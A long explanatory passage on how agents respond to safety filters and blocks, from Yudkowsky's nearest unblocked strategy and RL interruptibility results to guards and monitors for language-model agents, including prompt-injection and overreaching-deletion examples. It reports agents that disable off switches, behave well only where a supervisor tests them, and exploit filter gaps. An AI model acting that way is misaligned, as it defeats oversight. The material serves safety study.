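The agent may need a great deal of help first. If *n* numbers describe each situation and the agent acts for *T* steps, the proven upper limit on the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks only in proportion to *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+2)</sup>. Ignoring constant factors, the limit after a million steps is about 3% if *n* is 1, but 53% if *n* is 10, in which case it would take 10<sup>22</sup> steps to fall to 10%. This is a worst-case limit, so an agent in an easier environment might ask far less often. The agent must also be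 able to tell when a situation is unfamiliar, or it won't realise that it should ask. It doesn't need to know *L* or have a full description of what makes situations similar.

### Staying close to known-safe ground

An agent without a mentor can start with an action it knows is safe and gradually try riskier ones. Suppose a robot is looking for the fastest safe speed around a bend. At 1 metre per second its wheels slip sideways by 2 centimetres, and any slip over 5 centimetres is dangerous. If the robot knows that the slip grows by at most 10 centimetres for each extra metre per second, it can safely try 1.3 metres per second. If it then measures a slip of 3 centimetres, it can try 1.5. The robot uses each measurement to work out how much faster it can safely go, so it never has to slip dangerously to find out.

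SafeOpt, a well-known method of this kind, uses statistical estimates of an unknown function to judge whether an untried choice is safe. Oh and colleagues note that such methods usually need a rough model of how the system behaves, a set of states known to be safe, and a backup controller that can keep the system in those states. These methods also typically make failure very unlikely but can't rule it out. In the example, the robot relies on the limit of 10 centimetres, but if there is oil on the road, a small increase in speed could cause a much bigger slip.

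Even when the assumptions hold, the agent may miss good options that lie beyond a dangerous range. For example, a machine might vibrate dangerously at medium speeds but run smoothly at high ones. If it can change speed only gradually, it can't safely reach the high speeds, so the agent loses nothing by not trying them. But if the machine could skip the medium speeds, an agent that explores only near known-safe speeds would never learn that the high ones are safe too.

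Other cautious methods allow an action only if the agent can probably get back to where it was. This protects it from traps, but before trying an action, the agent must be able to predict whether it could return afterward. It would also have to refuse every useful action that can't be undone, such as cutting a piece of wood to size.

### Switching the critics off

A censor can deprive an agent of ideas as well as actions. In Minsky's draft, a student objects that someone whose critics prevented every mistake might become too conservative to have new ideas. Minsky agrees that some experts have learned so many ways for a project to go wrong that they find it hard to explore anything new.

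Minsky suggested a procedure for new problems. The person first switches off most of their critics and thinks of things they could do, without worrying whether they would work. They then switch many critics back on to examine the ideas, choose a promising one, and pursue it until a critic detects that they have stopped making progress. He compared the first stage to a brief mania and the next to a mild depression. He suspected that people often switch between them too quickly to notice, but he had no direct evidence.

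The procedure assumes that an idea is harmless if nobody acts on it. That is usually true of a plan for reaching the salt, but less true of a thought about a drug when an addict is trying not to have it. The procedure also assumes that the critics come back on in time. Minsky warns that a person with most of their critics off may feel certain of some great truth only because they can no longer question it.

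Switching critics off can bring back an option that a censor has kept out of mind, but it adds no new evidence about that option. Suppose an agent has barred the option worth 0.8 points because its only try led to a loss. With the censor off, the agent thinks of the option again, but if the critics evaluate it only by that loss once they are back on, they will reject it again. The procedure helps if the agent can judge the option in another way, for example by recognizing that a single loss proves little, by simulating the outcome, or by asking someone who has tried it. Otherwise the agent still has to decide whether finding out is worth the risk of another try.

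## How does a goal-directed agent respond to being blocked?

A goal-directed agent usually responds to a block by taking the best plan that remains, which may be almost the same as the blocked one. Some learning agents also start avoiding blocks, for example by keeping away from places where a supervisor might stop them. Others never take blocks into account, however often they run into them.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

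Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, used the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for the plan an agent falls back on when it is blocked. The argument on the *Nearest unblocked strategy* page of Arbital, a reference site that covers AI safety, is roughly as follows.

1. An agent chooses the plan that best serves its goal, and this plan turns out to be harmful.
2. The designers block the plan but leave the goal as it was.
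3. The block covers a description of the plan, which doesn't capture everything that is bad about it.
4. Some similar plans serve the goal almost as well, do harm for the same reason, and don't fit the description.
5. The agent searches for the best remaining plan, so it is likely to find one of these.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. Each fix its designers add seems to work until the AI can think of more options. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it thinks of giving people heroin. The designers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it plans to invent a new one. When they rule out all forcible drugging by the AI, it plans to build a separate machine to do the job, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise heroin.

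The story is a thought experiment. It shows how the premises lead to the conclusion but not how often they hold.

The fifth premise requires the agent to search for a substitute when a filter blocks its action. An agent that acts from a single fixed habit has no substitute ready. Brooks's robot sat still when the pull of its goal and the push of a wall cancelled out. But the search needn't be a good one. Yudkowsky imagines an early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that, it may move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

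The second premise is true of most filters, since they restrict an agent's actions without changing its goals. Penalties also fail when a forbidden act produces more value than the penalty takes away. In the story, the AI loses 100 units of value for each forbidden act, so if giving people heroin produced 150 units of happiness, the AI would do it and accept the penalty.

It is easier to describe everything bad in a small world than in a large one. In tic-tac-toe, designers who don't want the agent to play in the centre can check all nine squares and confirm that only one is the centre. They can't check every chemical to see whether it is poisonous. Although "poisonous" is a single word, the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated, and a list of examples would leave much of it out.

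The fourth premise seems the most likely to fail. Heroin serves the AI's goal through the same effect on the brain that makes it harmful, so a good substitute will probably do similar harm. But burning a hand doesn't help anyone get the salt, so once the path through the flame is blocked, the next best plan could be safe.

Even so, a search can settle on an action that the block only just permits. Suppose a diner is reaching for salt 60 cm away, with a candle halfway. The block forbids touching the flame, but skin burns within 3 cm of it. A diner who takes the shortest permitted path will pass right beside the flame and get burned, even though a path 5 cm to one side of the flame would be safe and less than 1 cm longer than the straight one.

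People sometimes find ways around laws, as Yudkowsky notes, though he considers people obeying the law a poor analogy for algorithms. From 1747, Britain charged a higher tax on houses with ten or more windows, and the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab found that an unusual number of houses had exactly nine.

### How a search finds a filter's errors

A block can also fail because the filter misses some harmful plans. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 plans are harmful, and a filter passes every harmless plan and catches each harmful one with a probability of 99%. On average, one harmful plan gets through.

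If the agent picks at random from the plans that pass, it does harm about once in 900 choices, or 0.1% of the time. Now suppose it takes the plan with the highest score, and every harmful plan scores higher than every harmless one. It will then do harm whenever at least one harmful plan gets through:

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63

The same filter is therefore more than 500 times as likely to fail. The agent only has to try its plans, from highest-scoring to lowest, until one passes. It can do this without knowing about the filter or trying to deceive it.

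More generally, if the filter misses each harmful plan with probability *m*, and *h* harmful plans score higher than the best harmless one, the chance of harm is 1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*h*</sup>. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Harm if the agent picks at random | Harm if it takes the top plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 63% |
| Only 10 harmful plans outscore the harmless ones | 0.1% | 10% |
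| Scores are unrelated to harm | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The filter misses 1 harmful plan in 10,000 | 0.001% | 1% |
| There are ten times as many plans of each kind | 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| The filter misses all 100 harmful plans together, with a probability of 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| The filter always misses one harmful plan, the highest-scoring | 0.1% | 100% |

Testing the filter on random plans would give much the same result in six of the seven cases, although an agent that takes its top-rated plan does harm anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of the time. To predict how such an agent will behave, we have to test the filter on the plans the agent rates highly.

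The most doubtful assumption is that the filter's errors on different plans are independent. A filter usually misses a plan for a reason, and the same reason may apply to many similar plans. If similar plans all pass or all fail, the agent has fewer separate chances to find a gap. But if whatever makes a plan effective also makes it hard to recognise as harmful, the errors will be concentrated among the plans the agent considers first.

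If the filter makes the same errors every time, the 63% is the chance that it has any gap at all. The agent will do harm every time it faces this choice if the filter has a gap, and never otherwise.

### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

An agent that learns by trial and error may find out about a block only from its effects, when it chooses one action and something else happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with a modified version of the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The standard model consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. They add a function

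*P<sub>A</sub>*(*a* | π, *s*)

which gives the probability that the agent carries out action *a* in state *s* if its policy is π. If nothing interferes, this is just the probability that the policy chooses *a*. A shield sets it to zero for every forbidden action. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who checks what the agent would do elsewhere before letting it act.

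To avoid such interference, an agent could move to states where the interference matters less, for instance by disabling its off switch first. It could also change its policy so that the supervisor has less reason to step in. Whether it learns to do either depends on how it updates its estimates.

Several common methods keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), each an estimate of the total future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. When the agent carries out *a*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′, it moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards

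*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The methods differ in the next action, *a*′, that they put into this formula:

- Q-learning uses whichever action has the highest value in *s*′.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the policy chooses in *s*′, even if a supervisor then replaces it.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually carries out in *s*′.

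If a supervisor always stops the agent in *s*′, a Q-learning agent still values *s*′ by the best action there, as if the supervisor would not step in. An empirical Sarsa agent gives *s*′ the low value that comes from being stopped, so it learns to avoid that state. But when it compares the actions in its present state, it still treats whichever one it picks as certain to be carried out.

Evolution strategies try many variants of a whole policy and shift towards those that earn more total reward, without keeping a table of values for separate steps. Anything that affects the total reward, including the supervisor, therefore shapes the policy.

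Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nothing modified the agent's actions. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, which is not always the case.

#### A supervisor who runs a simulation first

To compare the four methods, Langlois and Everitt built a small task in which the agent chooses between a simulation and the real world. In either place it can complete a job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the job earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it didn't choose. Whenever it enters the real world, a supervisor tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which loses it 3 points.

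Each method produced the same policy in all 100 training runs. The averages in the last column follow from the payoffs.

| Method | Place chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

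An honest agent that chose reality and completed the job in both places would average 1.8. Evolution strategies do better by producing an agent that behaves well only where the supervisor tests it. Empirical Sarsa avoids the supervisor by staying in the simulation. The other two agents try the exploit where the supervisor can see it, and the supervisor stops them nearly every time.

Langlois and Everitt say the two lowest-scoring methods are arguably the best, because agents trained with them make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. But a developer who compared the methods by reward alone would pick evolution strategies.

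#### The off switch and the whisky

Ignoring interference isn't always desirable. Langlois and Everitt also used two tasks that Jan Leike and colleagues designed in 2017, in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on the way unless the agent first disables its own off switch. In the other, the agent can get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its actions are random.

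Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Some Virtual Sarsa runs wavered between strategies on the off-switch task, probably because of a training setting. The methods split this way because the switch and the whisky both change the agent's later actions, and each method either takes such changes into account or doesn't.

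A designer can get the right behaviour in both tasks by deciding which action the agent records. If the agent records the action it chose before the whisky altered that choice, the whisky's effect becomes part of the environment, and a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid drinking. This works only if the interference depends on what the agent chooses in its present state, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who tests the whole policy.

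Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They point out that in a task with possible overrides, ignoring what is known about them generally reduces reward. A Q-learning agent is easy to override because its method doesn't account for the possibility of being overridden. An agent that plans with an accurate model of the world, including its supervisor, would account for it.

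### Interrupting an agent without teaching it to resist

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how people can repeatedly stop a learning agent without biasing what it learns. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone then has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather have it fetch boxes whenever the weather is dry.

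Orseau and Armstrong (2016) call an agent safely interruptible if it comes to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. They model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, so that it looks to the agent like its own decision to stop.

Another of their examples shows what goes wrong without this property. An agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 at every step, or move to a second state and earn 1, but people may interrupt it there. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, staying is worth 1.8 in total and moving is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions happen in the second state at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. An agent that learns about the interruptions will therefore stay in the first state to avoid them.

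Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa, which learns from the actions it carries out, is not. They repair Sarsa by having it learn from the action its own policy would have chosen, as Virtual Sarsa does. They also construct an ideal agent that no computer could run. It is safely interruptible in every deterministic environment a program could compute, but this guarantee is weaker because it covers only the agent's average performance over time.

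Their result for Q-learning requires several things:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other, so no mistake is permanent.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- An interruption therefore can't always succeed. Its chance of success must stay below 1 and approach 1 only gradually.

The last requirement is the most awkward. One schedule that satisfies the proof lets the agent ignore the stop button with probability 1/√*n* on its *n*th visit to a state, which is a 1 in 10 chance on the hundredth visit and 1 in 100 on the ten-thousandth. This may be acceptable for keeping a robot out of the rain, but it would be no use at a ledge, where one failure is too many and the first requirement also fails.

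A shield that always blocks an action also violates the second requirement. A Q-learning agent that records only the actions it carries out will never update its estimate of the blocked action's value. If that estimate started high, the agent may keep proposing the action forever.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct for the task, so their result protects learning from interruptions but doesn't make a bad goal safe. They also left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be made safely interruptible. Evolution strategies are one such method, and in the later experiments the unmodified version learned to disable the switch.

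An agent should take planned interruptions into account. If a robot's owners switch it off at 2 a.m. every night, for example, it should put down what it is carrying before then.

### Training with the shield on

An agent benefits from adapting to its filter if the filter is correct and permanent. Designers can allow this adaptation by running the filter during training, or prevent it by adding the filter after the agent has finished learning.

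Brorholt and colleagues compared training agents under a shield with adding the shield after training. In their cruise-control task, a simulated car had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. Agents trained under the shield scored 6,912 on average, where lower is better. Agents that got the shield only after training averaged 11,371 when the shield intervened by picking a safe action at random. They then tried to improve the results of adding the shield after training by changing how it picks actions.

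| When the shield was added | How it picks a safe action | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | the agent chooses | 6,912 | not applicable |
| after training | at random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| after training | to minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| after training | to minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| after training | by the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |

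None of these changes came close to closing the gap. The agents had learned strategies that relied on unsafe actions, and replacing those actions one at a time didn't make the strategies both safe and effective. Intervening less often didn't help either, since the shield that intervened least had the highest cost. Agents trained under a shield also did better in the other tasks, although all the tests were simulations.

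The mismatch can make a machine jerk back and forth. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, call this chattering, and it happens when a controller keeps issuing commands that would cross a limit and the filter keeps correcting them. When they flew a small drone along a set path with a filter on, a controller trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately than one trained without it, which followed the path poorly.

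The second controller had also paid a penalty whenever the filter corrected it:

training reward = task reward − α × (size of the correction)<sup>2</sup>

Here α sets the weight of the penalty for corrections. The penalty grows with the size of the correction, so the controller learns how far its proposed action was from a safe one before anything goes wrong. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that such changes improved final performance, reduced chattering and sped up learning. When episodes started from safe states, the filter also eliminated violations during training.

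An agent that trains this way may come to depend on the filter. If it has never had to brake for itself at a ledge, it may fail to brake when someone removes the filter. The penalty reduces this problem by giving the agent a reason to propose safe actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent always will.

These results fit a theorem by Oh and colleagues, who proved that a perfect filter needn't lower an agent's long-run performance. The agent doesn't have to know about the filter, but the filter has to run throughout training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same approach for robots in a competitive "touchdown" game, keeping one filter throughout training and deployment. The robots learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

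All of this assumes a good filter. If the filter has gaps, an agent that adapts to it can find them during training, and the learning method will reward the agent for using them. Langlois and Everitt mention that this happened with the filter that Saunders and colleagues trained for Atari games. The agent learned to produce situations that the filter misclassified. A correction penalty doesn't prevent this, because the agent receives no penalty for a harmful action that the filter misses.

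### Blocking outcomes, limiting the search and changing the goal

Designers could avoid the nearest unblocked strategy by blocking an outcome instead of plans that fit a description. For example, a shield for the robot near the ledge blocks any action that may lead to a dead end, whether the robot is speeding up, sliding or carrying out a manoeuvre that nobody has thought of. Similarly, a rule that limited the temperature of the diner's skin would keep the diner's hand out of the heat.

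This works well when the bad outcome is easy to define and the agent's model can predict it, as with falling off a ledge. The bad outcome is much harder to define for the AI that wants to make people happy. If its designers banned every outcome in which people take drugs, the AI might still alter people's brains to produce their own opiates, which is how Yudkowsky's story ends. An agent may also go right up to the edge of the permitted states, where errors in its model matter more than they would in the middle.

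Yudkowsky suggests letting the agent use only the kinds of plan that people have positively approved, rather than any plan they haven't prohibited. This prevents the agent from using bad plans that nobody anticipated, but it also rules out unanticipated good ones.

An agent that considers fewer plans is less likely to find a harmful one that the filter misses. In the example with 1,000 plans, suppose the agent draws ten at random, filters them and takes the best that passes. The chance that it draws such a plan is about 1%, compared with 63% for a full search. If the scores of the harmless plans are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best harmless plan among the ten will score about 90 on average, around a tenth less than the best harmless plan overall.

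In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a related method called a quantilizer. The agent picks at random from, say, the top tenth of its plans instead of always taking the best. Since it chooses from a tenth of the plans, it can be at most ten times as likely to do harm as an agent that picks at random from all of them, which here means about 1%. This bound helps only if a random choice is already very safe, and some tasks may need a plan so unusual that the agent would rarely pick it.

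Changing the goal addresses the cause more directly. A chess program needs no list of forbidden checkmates because its programmers can state exactly what counts as winning. Most goals can't be stated that exactly, but a partial improvement still helps. If a better goal left only five harmful plans scoring above the best harmless one, the chance of harm with the original filter would fall from 63% to about 5%.

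A designer can also change how a block affects the agent's reward. Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015 that an agent receive a reward whenever people interrupt it, to make up for what it loses. If the warehouse robot received 1 point for each box it couldn't carry because of rain, it would have no reason to stay indoors. But the amount has to be right, because at 2 points the robot would prefer to go out in the rain and have someone switch it off.

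In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, a critic whom he addresses as Paul agrees that an agent that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions is "totally doomed", but concludes that sensible designers won't build one. Paul says they should instead build agents that don't maximise anything explicitly defined, such as agents that act as a person would approve of. Yudkowsky replies that such an agent will probably turn out to be maximising something over a wide range of options once somebody specifies how it works. Evidence from simple learning agents can't settle their disagreement about which designs are possible. Q-learning shows that a trained agent needn't maximise the reward it actually receives, but a Q-learning agent's indifference to being blocked comes from its particular update rule.

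## How well do filters work on language-model agents?

Filters on language-model agents prevent most of the harm in many published tests, but the results depend on who chose the test cases and on what the filter does after it detects a risk. The filter in one commercial coding agent missed 17% of overreaching actions in its developer's test and 81% in an outside test that used ambiguous tasks.

### Three places for a filter

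A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act through tools, such as a command line or a web browser. To use a tool, the model writes a request, known as a tool call. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from when it writes its next step.

Suppose a user asks a language-model agent to delete old files from a project folder. The agent opens a file of notes in which someone has planted a line telling AI agents to delete the backups too. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A filter that checks new input before the model reads it could remove the line, add a warning or end the session.

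A filter could also check each proposed tool call. If the model generates a call to delete every file whose name begins with "report", the filter can block it because it would also delete this week's report.

The third possibility is a filter that considers a sequence of calls. The agent might move some files to a temporary folder and empty that folder ten steps later. Moving files is reversible and emptying a temporary folder is routine, so only a filter that considers both calls can detect that the user is about to lose those files.

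The filter on new input resembles a censor because it acts on a precursor of the action, while the filter on tool calls is a suppressor. A sequence filter can be either, depending on how early it acts. Refusing a deletion is safe, so blocking it at the last moment would be enough for this task if the filter could always recognise a harmful deletion.

### Rules checked at the moment of action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which users write rules for an agent. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For the file-clearing agent, the trigger could be any command the agent is about to run, and the condition could be that the command is destructive, such as `rm`, which deletes files. The response can be to ask the user, make the model re-examine its plan, take another action or stop.

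In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The user means their son but may also have a new colleague named Bob, so a rule makes the agent ask for confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member.

In the researchers' tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions, every hazardous action by simulated household robots, and every traffic violation by simulated cars. Checking the rules took milliseconds.

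When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules for the household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. Its rules for cars prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. A rule that requires approval for every `rm` will interrupt the agent each time it deletes a file the user wanted gone, and it will miss a deletion made through a Python script.

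### Predicting harm from past runs

A rule of this kind usually acts when harm is already close. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the risk earlier. In its example, a household robot turns on the stove and is then asked to fetch a package. Leaving the kitchen is harmless at first but becomes more dangerous the longer the robot stays away.

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no features that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a symbolic state.
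2. A program records the agent doing the task, 30 times in these tests, and translates each moment into a symbolic state.
3. It counts how often each state followed each other state and turns the counts into probabilities.
4. It treats these probabilities as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. From this it calculates *P*<sub>safe</sub>, the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state.
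5. While the agent works, the monitor looks up *P*<sub>safe</sub> for the present state and intervenes if it is below a threshold *θ*.

In the third step, a transition that never occurred in 30 runs may still be possible. The program therefore adds one to every count:

probability of going from *i* to *j* = (times *j* followed *i* + 1) ÷ (times the agent left *i* + number of states that could follow *i*)

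Suppose the records of a file-clearing agent give these probabilities:

| Present state | What happens next |
|---|---|
| has listed the files | 80% picks files by name, 20% picks them by a broad pattern |
| has picked files by name | 95% finishes safely, 5% switches to a broad pattern |
| has picked files by a broad pattern | 60% goes back to picking by name, 40% deletes something the user needs |

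Let *n* be the probability of staying safe after picking by name, and *b* the probability after picking by a broad pattern. Then

*n* = 0.95 + 0.05*b*  and  *b* = 0.6*n*

which gives *n* ≈ 0.98 and *b* ≈ 0.59. When the agent has only listed the files, *P*<sub>safe</sub> is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.59 ≈ 0.90. With *θ* at 0.7, the monitor intervenes only when the agent uses a broad pattern. With *θ* at 0.95, it intervenes as soon as the agent has listed the files, although nine out of ten runs would end safely from there.

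A shield would allow the broad pattern, because the agent can still go back and pick files by name. ProbGuard can warn about such states because it estimates what this particular agent tends to do. But its estimates may be wrong if the agent starts to behave differently than it did in the recorded runs.

#### Halting or re-prompting

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested two ways for a monitor to respond when a household agent risked breaking a rule. The agent ran on the language model GPT-4o mini in a simulator. The monitor either halted the agent or added a warning to the model's context and let the agent reconsider. The warning named the rule at risk and the evidence.

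| Response | *θ* | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At a threshold of 0.9, re-prompting cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and preserved 80.4% of baseline task completion. Halting cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but preserved less than 18% of baseline task completion. Without a monitor, the rates of unsafe behaviour and task completion add up to 100%, so every run seems to have ended either in harm or in a finished task. If so, more than half of the runs that the strictest setting halted would have finished safely.

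Re-prompting let the agent finish about as many tasks as halting at 0.3, with half as many unsafe runs. Re-prompting warns the agent, which gives it a chance to find a safer way to finish, such as turning off the stove before it leaves. But the agent can ignore the warning, so re-prompting is a poor choice where even one failure is unacceptable.

Thirty runs per task is a small sample. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee for the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The Markov assumption can also fail. If the features leave out whether the agent made a backup an hour ago, the monitor will give the same estimate with or without one.

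The researchers also tried the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. With *θ* at 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms, but it warned of violations an average of 15.84 seconds ahead in the best scenario and 0.01 seconds ahead in the worst. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came with *θ* at 0.7, but at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run.

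### Checking the context before the next step

*PROACT-Agent* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the filter after each tool call. A guard checks everything in the agent's context, including the new result, and ends the session if the agent shouldn't continue. The researchers trained the guard, a small language model, on records of other agents' work. They cut each record into stages and had several models judge at which stage the agent should have stopped. They discarded everything after that stage, because a working guard would never let the agent get that far.

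The guard was trained on two collections of records and tested on two others, to check whether it had learned more than the quirks of its training records. It caught 87.7% of the unsafe contexts, and 95.5% of the contexts it flagged were unsafe. When the test records came from the same collections as the training records, it caught 96.2% of the unsafe contexts.

The guard stopped at exactly the right stage in 90.63% of the unsafe records from unfamiliar sources, compared with 58% and 60% for two existing guards. The existing guards hadn't been trained on the researchers' data, which may explain part of the difference.

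The researchers then tested the guard on a working agent in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks that contain planted instructions. Without the guard, 2,173 of 10,439 attacks (20.82%) succeeded. With it, 42 (0.40%) succeeded, all in the travel tasks. These figures exclude attacks that only try to make the agent fail, because a guard that ends the session would also make the agent fail.

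The guard wrongly blocked 7 of 97 clean runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 14%.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their guard can't undo a tool call that has already produced a result. The guard could stop the file-clearing agent after it reads the planted line about backups. But if the agent's first call deletes the wrong files, the guard checks the context only after they are gone. The researchers scored the guard on recorded runs using labels produced by models, and they haven't systematically compared those labels with human judgement.

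### Replacing a risky action with a safe one

All of these filters can stop the agent, which is dangerous if the agent is steering a car. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail called ReGuard that replaces a risky action instead. It works like a post-posed shield, except that it learns from simulated outcomes which actions are safe and takes a written description of the situation as input.

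The designers first define a margin, which measures how far the world is from failure. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. ReGuard then learns to estimate

*V*(*z*) = the highest value, over all policies, of the smallest margin from now on

where *z* is the agent's present information. If *V*(*z*) is below zero, even the best policy will fail, so the agent is in a dead end. A similar estimate, *Q*(*z*, *a*), gives the smallest margin if the agent takes action *a* now and does its best afterwards. ReGuard allows *a* if *Q*(*z*, *a*) is above zero and otherwise carries out the action with the highest estimate.

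Suppose an agent has a $50 budget and a cart with items costing $40, $35, $20 and $5, and it can remove two items before checkout. Removing the $40 item and then the $35 one leaves $25 in the cart. Removing the $5 item first seems to help, but it makes the budget impossible to meet, since removing the $40 item next still leaves $55.

In the driving test, ReGuard chose whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. It reached the goal in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a similar system that had the exact positions of the obstacles. GPT-5, with little reasoning and no special training, reached the goal in 39.5%.

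Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter on three small language models and compared it with a classifier that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. The classifier barely improved the success rate, even with a good recovery policy, because it often detected danger too late for the car to recover. The classifier had the lowest failure rate when it could stop the simulation, but a real car can't stop that way.

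ReGuard was also too optimistic about its own ability to recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy failed.

The shopping test had only eight starting carts, so it is weak evidence that ReGuard does better than the small model it is based on. ReGuard kept seven carts within budget, as did GPT-4o, and the small model kept five.

In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by another language model. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, they fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers had told ReGuard the right manoeuvre, so this tested how well it timed and phrased the advice.

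Pandya and colleagues point out that their method needs a simulator that reliably signals harm. Such a simulator is feasible for a car or a budget, but one for the file-clearing agent would have to determine which files the user still needs.

### Approving commands in a coding agent

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs software. It used to ask for approval before it ran commands or changed files, and users accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that takes over most of these decisions.

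The software allows some actions without a check, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. Another language model, used as a classifier, checks the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

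One of Anthropic's examples resembles the file-clearing task. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project). The agent found branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic designed the classifier to block such a command because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

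The classifier has two stages. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged.

| | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | Missed, 52 real overreaching actions | Missed, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The sample included only 52 overreaching actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

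Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, the filter can block more harmless actions than dangerous ones if dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the filter would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guards can tell what a user has authorised, using pairs of cases with the same operation but different authorisations. Results varied widely, and in one comparison three guards judged both cases correctly in 4, 20 and 23 of 24 pairs.

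#### What the agent does after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user to step in. A false block therefore usually means only that the agent has to try again.

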